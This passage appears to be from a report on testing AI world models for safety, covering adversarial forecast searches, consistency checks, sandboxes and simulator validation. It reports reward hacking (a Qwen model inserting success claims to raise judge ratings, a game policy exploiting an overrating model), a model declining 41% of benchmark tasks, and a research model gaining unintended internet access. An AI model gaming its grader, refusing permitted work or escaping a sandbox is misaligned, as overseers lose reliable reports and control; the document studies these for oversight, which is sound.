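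The experiment used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a learned component. A gradient search adjusted the starting conditions to produce very low pressure at the target point, with penalties for large adjustments and for abrupt changes in the first hour of the forecast. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated Hurricane Fiona turned sharply west and reached the coast with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Hurricane Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa. Without the adjustments, the model put a storm of 976 hPa near Nova Scotia. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into storms stronger than Sandy.

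An extreme forecast found by the search could be a real danger that emergency planners should know about or a mistake in the model, because the search rewards low pressure in either case. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows how easily such mistakes can be produced. Changes that looked like natural noise made the AI weather model GenCast predict extreme events that didn't exist, and other changes made it miss real ones.

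Hakim and Agrawal looked for signs of model error in several ways. Two finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, whose learned components were trained separately, produced the storm in almost the same place, at 927 and 929 hPa. The storm is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one network, but the versions share a design and could share its mistakes. The storm grows by merging with a trough of cold air, so they also compared the trough with weather-balloon records. The trough reached −22 °C, and the record lows at two Virginia stations around that date are between −20 and −23 °C, so such a trough would be extreme but not absurd.

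Two problems also cast doubt on this result. The version of the model used for the search is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and its ordinary forecast of Fiona never fell below 976 hPa, when the real storm was at about 930 to 935 hPa. The new storm's strength depends on an arbitrary setting, the penalty on large adjustments. Multiplying that penalty by five weakens the storm to 940 hPa, and removing it strengthens the storm to 896 hPa.

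The most informative next test would be to run the same starting conditions in a conventional high-resolution model, which Hakim and Agrawal leave to future work. The storm would be much more credible if it appeared there too; otherwise, at least one of the models would be wrong about this case. For searches that use very small changes, an easier check is to repeat the run on different hardware. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), the rapid growth of tiny disturbances in several AI weather models was numerical noise from graphics processors, and it shrank or vanished on ordinary processors.

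### Recognising an error without an outcome

Testers can find some of a world model's errors without waiting to see what happens. If a simulated atmosphere gains mass from nowhere, the simulation violates conservation of mass. Symmetry gives a similar test. If a tester mirrors a scene in which a box is pushed across a table, the box's predicted path should be mirrored too. If it isn't, at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

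Physical variables also constrain each other. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026), researchers gave four AI weather models perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast, then checked whether the models also corrected the other variables, as real weather physics would require. A graph-based model did worst and became unstable in one setting.

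The rules of probability provide a check on models that give probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave 40% to one range, 38.3% to the next, and 81.7% to the two combined. The real probabilities of the two ranges must add up to the combined probability, so at least one of the three answers is off by at least 1.1 points. Andrews and Sarkar calculated this minimum error over all 14 questions about each stock. It averaged 0.2 points for the most consistent model and 20 points for the least consistent.

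The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although their Brier scores differed much less than their consistency did. Some consistency rules are more informative about accuracy than others. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules on two sets of questions about real events. Under one rule, the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. The correlation between violations of this rule and worse Brier scores was 0.92 on one set and 0.71 on the other. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

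Enforcing some of these rules didn't reliably improve a forecaster's accuracy, and Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies several of them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a method that improved both consistency and accuracy by examining the forecaster's reasoning before reconciling conflicting answers. But no consistency check can find a mechanism that the model omits. For example, a model that leaves out the weak valve can give a zero chance of failure at every pressure, and those answers are consistent with one another. Like disagreement within an ensemble, inconsistency gives a lower limit on the error but no upper limit.

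A slower simulator that people already trust can catch such errors if it includes the missing mechanism. Co and colleagues compared six world models with three robot simulators on more than 18,000 cases. In some scenes, the robot arm appeared to touch an object but didn't, and a model passed if it predicted that the arm would move and the object would stay still. The models passed only 39% of the time on average in these scenes.

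Their block-stacking example shows how large a blind spot can be. In the simulator, the task failed once a disturbance to the arm's commands exceeded 0.05 units. One world model kept predicting success up to 1.78 units, about 36 times that limit. If the simulator is right, the model's predictions of success are wrong throughout that range. Such errors can also affect anything trained on the predictions. When Co and colleagues trained policies for one task on videos from three of the models, all three policies succeeded 78% to 86% of the time under ordinary conditions. Under unfamiliar conditions they succeeded 53%, 34% and 21% of the time, matching the order suggested by the models' test results.

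A red team also needs to test its error detector. Co and colleagues had an AI judge decide whether predicted videos followed the robot's commands. For unusual commands, the judge marked 92% of the videos as following the command, while people marked 42%. A red team relying on that judge would have missed most of the failures.

When a world model and a simulator disagree, a small experiment can sometimes resolve the disagreement. For example, an engineer could put one spare valve on a test bench and raise the pressure until it fails, losing only that valve.

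### How planners find errors unintentionally

An AI that plans with a world model also searches for the model's errors, even if nobody intends it to, because picking the plan with the highest estimated value favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose the AI compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's estimates of their value are unbiased, with random errors that follow a bell curve. The estimate for the plan it picks will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average.

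*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when this can be avoided. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, in finite environments where policies can vary continuously, a model that does not rank all policies correctly must put some pair in the wrong order, not merely fail to distinguish some policies. The only exception is when every policy is equally good, either according to the model or in reality. The result still holds if the planner considers only policies that are close to the best.

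The reversals can be small if the model is accurate and the planner doesn't look far ahead. Suppose each step earns at most one point and the gap is at most 1% per step. If the model scores one policy higher but the other is actually better, the paper's formula implies that, with an effective planning horizon of 10 steps, the predicted and actual margins can't both exceed about 0.8 points out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 50 points out of 100, so the model could score a terrible policy far above a much better one.

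Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured this problem in a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. Kieto trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of the game and tested it in the real game after every update. In two training runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. During a collapse, the reward inside the model correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23). Real kills and deaths fell too, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for safe play, and the training penalised deaths.

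The model predicted the right number of tower falls on its original data, but in games played by the final policy it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred. Testing on the original data wouldn't have revealed this error. A red team should therefore include plans from the actual planner among its test cases and update them whenever the planner changes.

Exploitation isn't always severe. On a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned after every step. This approach works when the planner can observe a mistake and recover from it, so it offers little protection against a single irreversible action.

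### What an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose testers draw 100,000 situations at random from those an AI will meet, compare the world model with a trusted simulator on each, and find no serious disagreement. They can then be 95% confident, by the 3/N rule, that the model and simulator seriously disagree in at most about 0.003% of such situations.

If the testers do find failures, they can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge what they have missed. Suppose they find 40 kinds of failure in 100,000 tests, and 12 of these kinds occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of tests, or 12/100,000 (0.012%). This is because any of the tests could equally well have come last, and for 12 of them the failure would then have been of a new kind.

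I. J. Good and Alan Turing invented the estimate while breaking German naval codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still missing from the collection. Even a tester who has found no bugs can count the kinds of program behaviour seen only once and use that count to estimate the chance that the next input will show a new kind. A first bug would be a new kind of behaviour, so this estimate is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug.

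The estimate can be too low by luck. It is zero if every kind of failure seen so far has appeared at least twice, even though unseen kinds may remain. It can also be far too high when many new things appear together. In an example from Lee and Böhme (2025), *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, the hundredth test enters an unexplored part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code, which raises the estimated probability of a discovery from 4% to over 1,000%. They instead count the tests that contain something seen only once, which gives 3% here. On real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of the usual method's. Testers of a world model could likewise count the simulated runs that contain an event seen only once, instead of counting the events themselves.

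All these calculations assume random, independent tests. Most modern fuzzers are adaptive, using the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk for adaptive fuzzers. A fuzzer's chance of finding a particular bug rises as its search improves, so early tests are a poor guide to later ones. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop too early, even though reaching the required risk level would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

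Random testing can miss failures that a gradient search finds. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, similar in size to those the gradient search had found, and none produced anything like the new storm. By the 3/N rule, fewer than about 0.3% of such random changes would. Yet the gradient search found such a storm within 1,000 rounds. A bound from random testing is therefore valid for an AI that meets situations at random, but not for a planner that optimises against the model, which is more like the gradient search.

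If an adaptive search finds no errors, any remaining errors are hard to find by that method. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its estimate of residual risk to attackers whose resources and search method are no better than the tester's. For a world model, the red team must be compared with the AI that will use the model to plan. If a red team examines a million plans and the AI later examines a billion, the red team's failure to find an error is weak evidence that the AI won't find one.

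Rare-event sampling is adaptive but can give unbiased probabilities because it tracks how much each run counts. In practice, its estimates can be badly wrong if the search is poorly guided. When Lancelin and colleagues used a standard guide, the current temperature, the search found no heatwaves stronger than those expected about once a century, which falsely suggested that heatwaves couldn't get hotter.

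### Confirmed failures and tested repairs

A successful search doesn't need any of these statistical premises. If the model gives an action a 0.1% chance of harm and the action causes harm in every trial, the model is wrong about that action, however the red team found it. Overseers can then block similar actions, shrink the validated domain or try to repair the model.

They can also measure whether a repair worked. Kieto retrained the game model on recent real games played by the policy. On new games, the predicted number of tower falls dropped from 1.79 to 1.16 times the real number. To test whether the retrained model produced better policies, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained policies in each from the same starting point. The policies won 49.0% of real games after training in the old model and 58.2% after training in the new one. The repair was incomplete, since heroes in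 the new model still died less than half as often as in reality, and the final policy took reckless risks in real games. The repair also relied on losing many real games, which would be unacceptable if each loss were a catastrophe.

Collecting data where a model is weak can be efficient. Hansen and Wang found that errors concentrated in situations with little training data, and their targeted search adapted a model to new simulated environments with as few as 50 recorded runs. *MEND* (2026) describes a method that instead detects suspicious parts of a prediction and moves them towards states that look valid. This could remove nonsense from a simulation, but it might also remove a realistic event that has never happened before.

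A red team that has found 200 failures can use 100 to repair the model and keep the other 100 for testing. If the repaired model also does better on the test failures, the repair generalises beyond the examples used to make it. The team should then search again with a different method, because retraining may have removed the warning signs that guided the first search but left the errors in place.

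## Sandboxes as closed worlds

Kieto could safely repair the game model by losing real games because a lost game harms nobody. A sandbox gives testers the same freedom for other tasks. It is an environment where an AI can act without affecting anything outside, such as a copy of a company's network with no connection to the real one. Ideally it is a closed world, meaning that all its relevant states and causes are known and contained within it.

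A closed sandbox removes most of the obstacles that keep a safety world model from building a track record. Outcomes arrive in seconds, so testers can grade thousands of predictions a day. If the AI deletes the customer database, they restore it from a saved copy. They can also try several actions from the same saved state, including ones the AI didn't choose and ones a checker would block, and grade the prediction for each. This lets them count false alarms as well as missed harms.

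Testers can also record facts that the AI can't see. For *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), researchers built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. Within each pair, the screen and the next action were identical, but a hidden fact, such as the contents of the clipboard, changed the action's result. Two world models that predicted from the screen alone never got both halves of a pair right. With the recorded hidden state, they got 84% to 100% of the pairs right, depending on the kind of hidden fact. With the full history of earlier screens and actions instead, they got about half right for the clipboard, but at most 14% for files, ordered lists and timers.

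### Checking every case

If a closed world is small enough, testers can check all of it. Suppose a program has 20 on-off settings and accepts 50 commands. That makes about 52 million combinations of settings and command, which a sandbox can try in about 15 hours at 1,000 per second. If the world model predicts every result correctly, the model gap for that program is zero, with no statistical error. With 60 settings, the same check would take almost two billion years, so testers would have to draw a sample.

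Testing each combination once is enough only if the program always responds to the same combination the same way and the model predicts from the current settings alone. Many AI world models predict from the whole history of actions. Such a model can be right about a state after one history and wrong about the same state after another. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With two choices per step, there are about 10³⁰ histories of 100 steps, so even a small world can have too many histories to check exhaustively.

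### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested models of this kind against worlds with known rules. One world was the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained networks similar to language models to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and turns so far, without giving them the map. One network was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks through the city.

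The usual test is whether the predicted next turn is legal, and both networks passed it almost every time. But a model that has learned nothing can also pass this test. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. Someone who picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Their own test compares pairs of routes. If two routes bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. If the routes end at different intersections, some continuation is legal after only one of them, though the difference may appear only several turns later. The model should accept that continuation after that route and reject it after the other.

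Vafa and colleagues also forced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Same continuations accepted at the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Differences between places detected | 20% | 100% |
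| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of them would include at least one. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. For a safety model, a detour corresponds to a new policy that leads to familiar situations in an unfamiliar way.

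The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random deviations from a correct map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a different explanation by examining the random-walk model's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to place the taxi elsewhere, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position. The model therefore contained a good map and used it, but its record of the taxi's position sometimes became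 unreliable. Its internal codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the correct one weakens late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Situations like this made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of a test with more distant destinations. Strengthening the signal cut the share of rides with an illegal turn in that test from 8.5% to 2.7%, but raised success on a detour test only from 63% to 72%.

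The same method could read the position for only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, so the original diagnosis seems right for that model. An overseer gets wrong predictions in either case, but a model that loses track of its position needs different training from one that never learned the map.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model produced a more accurate map when it also learned to predict its own next internal state. This extra objective made little difference on the detour test of Beckmann and colleagues, where a model trained this way completed 78.5% of routes, compared with 77.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

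Chess is also a closed world, but it has far too many possible games to check them all. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines a model as sound if it makes a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, and searches for counterexamples with an adversary. The adversary plays only legal moves, choosing the one after which the model gives the most probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models trained for the study was sound. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when it chose the moves for both sides, in 67% against random moves, and in 97% against the adversary. Each percentage is correct for the way its games were generated, so a sandbox result is incomplete without a description of who chose the actions.

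### Predicting the results of commands and clicks

The closed worlds most relevant to AI agents are made of software. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, which take an action such as a terminal command or a click and predict the resulting output or page as text. Some are language models that make the prediction directly. Others are programs, written by a language model, that simulate the environment. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for office software that first predicts a description of what will change on the screen and then an image of the next screen. An agent can use these predictions to compare several actions before carrying one out.

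Sandboxes make these predictions easy to grade because testers can run the action and compare the outputs, though they still have to decide what counts as a match. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, introduced a benchmark of 2,170 predictions about terminals, websites, phones and other software. An AI judge compares each prediction with the recorded output and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The contents of a file must match exactly, while a timestamp need only be plausible. The team's larger world model averaged 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3. These scores are average ratings, not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

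A model can also learn to exploit its judge. During training, the Qwen model learned to insert statements that an operation had succeeded, which raised its ratings without making its predictions more accurate. The team responded by checking some outputs with ordinary programs, which such statements can't influence.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) used stricter grading. In each of its 1,632 tasks, a model sees a history of actions and results and predicts the result of the next action. The correct answers come from running the actions, and a prediction fails if any value in it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% even though it declined 41% of the tasks, which counted as failures. The smaller Qwen world model had come within two points of GPT-5.4 on its own developers' benchmark but scored only 14.5% on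 *GlobeBench*.

The average score over 20 models was 43% for actions that changed nothing and 27% for actions that changed only the things they named. For actions that also changed something they didn't name, it was 5%, and even GPT-6 Astra scored only 34%. Safety often depends on such side effects, as when deleting one folder breaks a program that uses it. However, nearly all of these tasks are artificial audits with long histories and long answers, so the low scores don't measure the difficulty of side effects alone. In one task, the answer depended on a number that changed dozens of times over 720 turns and never appeared in the output. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262 and then applied all the rules correctly to it.

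Performance is much better in simpler worlds. Li and colleagues cite about 99% accuracy per step in text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments. By the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula, that still gives only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Program output is harder to predict, and *MLE-World* (2026) reports 62.8% agreement with the real output for machine-learning experiments.

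GlobeBench grades only one step after a correct history, so it doesn't measure how errors build up or whether a planner exploits them. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a test that does. An agent works through a task inside the world model, and testers then replay its actions in the real environment. If a plan succeeds in the model and fails in the replay, the model wrongly predicted the results of actions that the agent chose while relying on it.

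Some agents already use predicted consequences as a safeguard. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model predict the immediate and long-term effects of each action and compare them with written safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to propose something else. In the paper's example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to make one project run, which looks harmless but breaks other programs that need the old version. On two sets of sandbox tasks, agents with this safeguard behaved safely more than 97.6% of the time. That is a good result for the combined system, but it doesn't show how often the predictions were right, because an agent can also stay safe when a false alarm stops it.

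### What 30,000 clean episodes show

To estimate how often a checker with a world model lets a harm through, testers can draw tasks at random from a large collection and start each one in a fresh copy of the sandbox, with the checker blocking actions as it would in use. An episode fails if it causes a harm that the model didn't predict. If none of 30,000 episodes fails, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that at most about one episode in 10,000 would contain an unpredicted harm.

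If each episode takes 30 seconds and 100 copies run at once, this takes two and a half hours, and the three million episodes needed to show a rate of one in a million take about ten days. Afterwards, the testers can restore the saved states and try the blocked actions to see how many would have been harmless.

This guarantee applies only to that sandbox and that way of drawing episodes. If just 300 of the 30,000 episodes involve deleting files, they show only that the rate for such episodes is at most about 1%. If the developers retrain the AI, the testers need a new set of episodes. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who picks the worst possible task instead of drawing at random, as the chess adversary showed.

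### When the sandbox isn't closed

The calculation also assumes that the sandbox is closed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, after a research model gained limited internet access. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a setup error had given the models it was testing more initial access to a simulated company network than intended.

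These cases violate different parts of the premise. An AI with internet access can cause harm that a reset won't undo and that the sandbox may not record, so testers can count a harmful episode as clean. If the starting state is wrong, testers may record every outcome correctly but attribute the results to the wrong conditions.

Incomplete resets are less dramatic but can greatly weaken the statistical bound. Suppose all the copies share a server that the testers restore only every 300 episodes. One leftover file could affect every episode in a batch. In the worst case, the 30,000 episodes amount to 100 independent trials, which support a bound of about 3% per batch instead of one in 10,000 per episode.

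Testers can look for such problems by running the same episode twice and comparing the results. Saban and colleagues keep the software for each task unchanged, because an update could make a correct prediction wrong. Matching results are reassuring, but they don't rule out an outside influence that affects both runs equally. Engineers can also remove network hardware and log everything that crosses the boundary. Even then, a weaker AI's failure to escape is little evidence that a stronger one would fail, because the stronger one may find a route that nobody knew existed.

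### Why ARIA started with cybersecurity

Software also suits the mathematical approach to safety, because people designed it and can often describe it exactly. This is partly why Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), changed direction. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

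In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explained why the programme had cancelled a competition to fund a specialised AI team. He thought general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the needed abilities. The programme moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. It also broadened its applications to include purely digital systems, because Dalrymple now expected AI to change society sooner and because information technology gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure. The leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

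In May 2026, the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* by Ammann, the programme's current director, made cybersecurity the initial focus. Ammann argues for this choice because AI is making cyberattacks easier, so better defences are urgent, and because there is already evidence that verified software works. In HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proofs for larger systems used to take too much expert labour, which AI can now reduce. Ammann also acknowledges that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

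Engineers can verify a firewall, like the trading program that can't lose more than $1,000, without doing the hardest part of modelling people, because the proof can allow the attacker to send any data. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password, or a hardware fault that the model omits. Engineers can look for omitted hardware faults by attacking the finished device in a sandbox. Verified components could also make the sandbox's own boundary more trustworthy.

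The new direction therefore postpones modelling an open environment. Ammann wants to move on to hardware, medical devices, energy and transport as the tools improve, and eventually to scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems and economies. For those scientific models, the thesis says verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would be a much weaker result, since a consistent model can still omit a mechanism.

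## Carrying sandbox results into the open world

Suppose 30,000 clean episodes in a copy of a company's network show that an AI causes an unpredicted harm in at most one episode in 10,000. The company then connects the AI to the real network, where a contractor regularly uploads spreadsheets that overwrite part of the customer database. The copy had no contractor, so none of the episodes tested how the AI handles these uploads.

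A sandbox is itself a model of the open world, so it has a model gap too, and running more episodes doesn't shrink it.

Three kinds of difference contribute to this gap:

- The conditions differ, for example because the real environment has lighting, traffic or data that the sandbox lacked.
- The AI takes actions in use for which nobody has checked the sandbox's response. This matters little for an exact copy of a program but a great deal for a learned simulator.
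- The setting is artificial, and people or the AI itself behave differently in a test.

If the open world differs from the sandbox only in how often familiar conditions occur, engineers can reweight the test results, as in weighted conformal prediction, but this can't account for conditions that were absent from the sandbox, such as a contractor's involvement.

### A ladder of evidence for learned simulators

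Testers can copy an office program but not a road or a kitchen, so engineers have long written physics simulators for physical tasks. Researchers now also run a policy inside a world model that generates video and record whether the policy succeeds or crashes.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that this reverses the usual roles in safety testing, where a trusted simulator tests an untrusted policy. Engineers can check a physics-based simulator part by part against measurements, but a generative model produces scenes that nobody has recorded. Its training data also come mostly from drivers who chose sensible actions, so it has little basis for predicting what follows a reckless one. They therefore propose a ladder of five levels that a simulator should climb before anyone counts its results as safety evidence:

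| Level | What the evidence must show | Tested on two driving models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | The generated video looks real and stays coherent | Yes |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Yes |
| L2 | Within stated conditions and a stated time horizon, the simulator reacts as the real world does, and it refuses other inputs | Only the horizon, and not against real behaviour |
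| L3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure | No |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results in reality | No |

The two models were Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each generated 400 short clips in response to commands such as turning or speeding up. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from each clip.

| | Vista | Epona |
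| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference from real footage (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Car carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Path ended within 3 metres of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Time for which the average path error stayed within 1.8 metres | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Both models follow commands more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. But someone who chose a simulator by video quality would pick Vista, which follows commands less well than Epona. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Vista's clips came with the benchmark while Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's themselves. A single pair of models can show that a simulator with better video may follow commands less well, but not how often this happens.

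Even Epona's 3.2-second horizon is too short to cover the emergency stop in the earlier example, where a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 m/s² needs six seconds to stop. That horizon also measures only how long the car in the video follows its command. Nobody compared the simulated car's motion with a real car's, and neither model had a novelty detector to refuse unfamiliar inputs, so neither reached L2. Oefinger and colleagues say that general methods for L2 don't exist yet, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

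### Correlation with real results

Robotics researchers have begun to collect the evidence that L4 requires. They run several policies in a world model and on real robots, then compare the success rates. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard for eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six. In *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation over 12 combinations of policy and task was 0.95, while two other world models reached 0.33 and 0.67 on the same comparison.

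A high correlation means that the simulator ranks policies well, but the rates it estimates can still be wrong. If three policies cause harm in 2%, 4% and 6% of real runs, and a simulator gives 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%, the correlation is 1 even though every estimate is ten times too low. In *ProWorld*'s results, the fitted line puts the simulated success rate at 0.82 times the real one plus 10.5 percentage points, so a policy that always failed in reality would seem to succeed about one time in ten. Without failed attempts in the training data, the intercept was 18.4 points.

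*GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator should preserve the policies' ranking, success and risk profile, but its key measure is again a correlation between success rates. That is the right measure for choosing the better of two robots, but an overseer needs the rates themselves to decide whether either robot is safe enough to use.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested a video model against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight policies accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the real ones. To test changed conditions, the researchers edited the first image of a scene, adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then built the same scene in reality. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most, followed by new backgrounds,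 and its success rates across these changes correlated at 0.86 with the real ones. This is good evidence about changed conditions, but only for changes the researchers thought of. The simulated episodes lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

The direction of the error can also depend on the policy. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a video model partly on data from one robot policy, then used it to evaluate that policy with and without random noise in its actions. They compared its estimates with results from a conventional simulator, not a real robot. On average across four sets of tasks, the original policy succeeded 67% of the time, while the world model estimated 42%. With a little noise, the policy succeeded 9% of the time, but the world model estimated 50%.

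The model ranked three levels of noise correctly, and Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it preserves rankings. But these averages put the noisy policy above the original one, which in reality was about seven times as successful. The estimates have standard errors of around 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the overestimate for the noisy policy is too large to dismiss as chance. The published version, *WorldGym*, reports that simulated success rates correlate highly with those of real robots. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that such agreement depends on which policies people test. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

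### Failing actions that look successful

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for such overestimates. Robot training data usually contain only one action per situation, most often a successful one. A model can then fit the data by learning that the situation ends well, without learning how the action affects the outcome.

To test this, they altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and ran the altered sequences in a simulator to see which failed. On one set of tasks, a released world model predicted success for 79% of the 484 sequences that failed and about 70% of the 1,196 that succeeded, so its predictions distinguished the two no better than chance.

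Further training on altered sequences with known outcomes reduced those figures to 30% and 62%. The retrained model was better at recognising failures, but it also rejected more actions that would have worked. On a different set of tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes, so the low figure doesn't show that it could tell the two apart.

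In two tests on a real robot arm, a model trained further on successes alone generated a success-like video for 27 of 30 failing sequences, while two repaired models did so for 10 and 12. Failures made by altering demonstrations separated the predicted values of successes and failures about nine times as far as the same number of failures from the robot's own attempts. This is probably because an altered demonstration shows two actions with different results from the same starting point.

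*DreamTrue* (2026) found the same kind of error in other models, which showed tasks as completed after failed grasps. Its training method cut the average error in success rates, measured against a simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. But a model that is accurate on one task may not be accurate on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on two real tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that the most accurate model depended on the task and on what was measured.

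### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Real-world trials are slow. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. Even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is probably above 83% under the conditions tested.

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, adapted it to robots under the name SureSim. Engineers simulate the policy in *M* scenes and repeat *n* of them, chosen at random, on the real robot. If *f* is the simulated result and *y* the real one, the estimate of the real success rate is:

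(1/*M*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*)

The first sum covers all the simulated scenes, and the second covers only the repeated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In the 100 scenes that engineers repeat, it succeeds 78 times in simulation and 69 times in reality. The correction is −9 percentage points, so the estimate is 71%. The repeated scenes are a random sample, so the correction equals the simulator's error on average, and the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is inaccurate.

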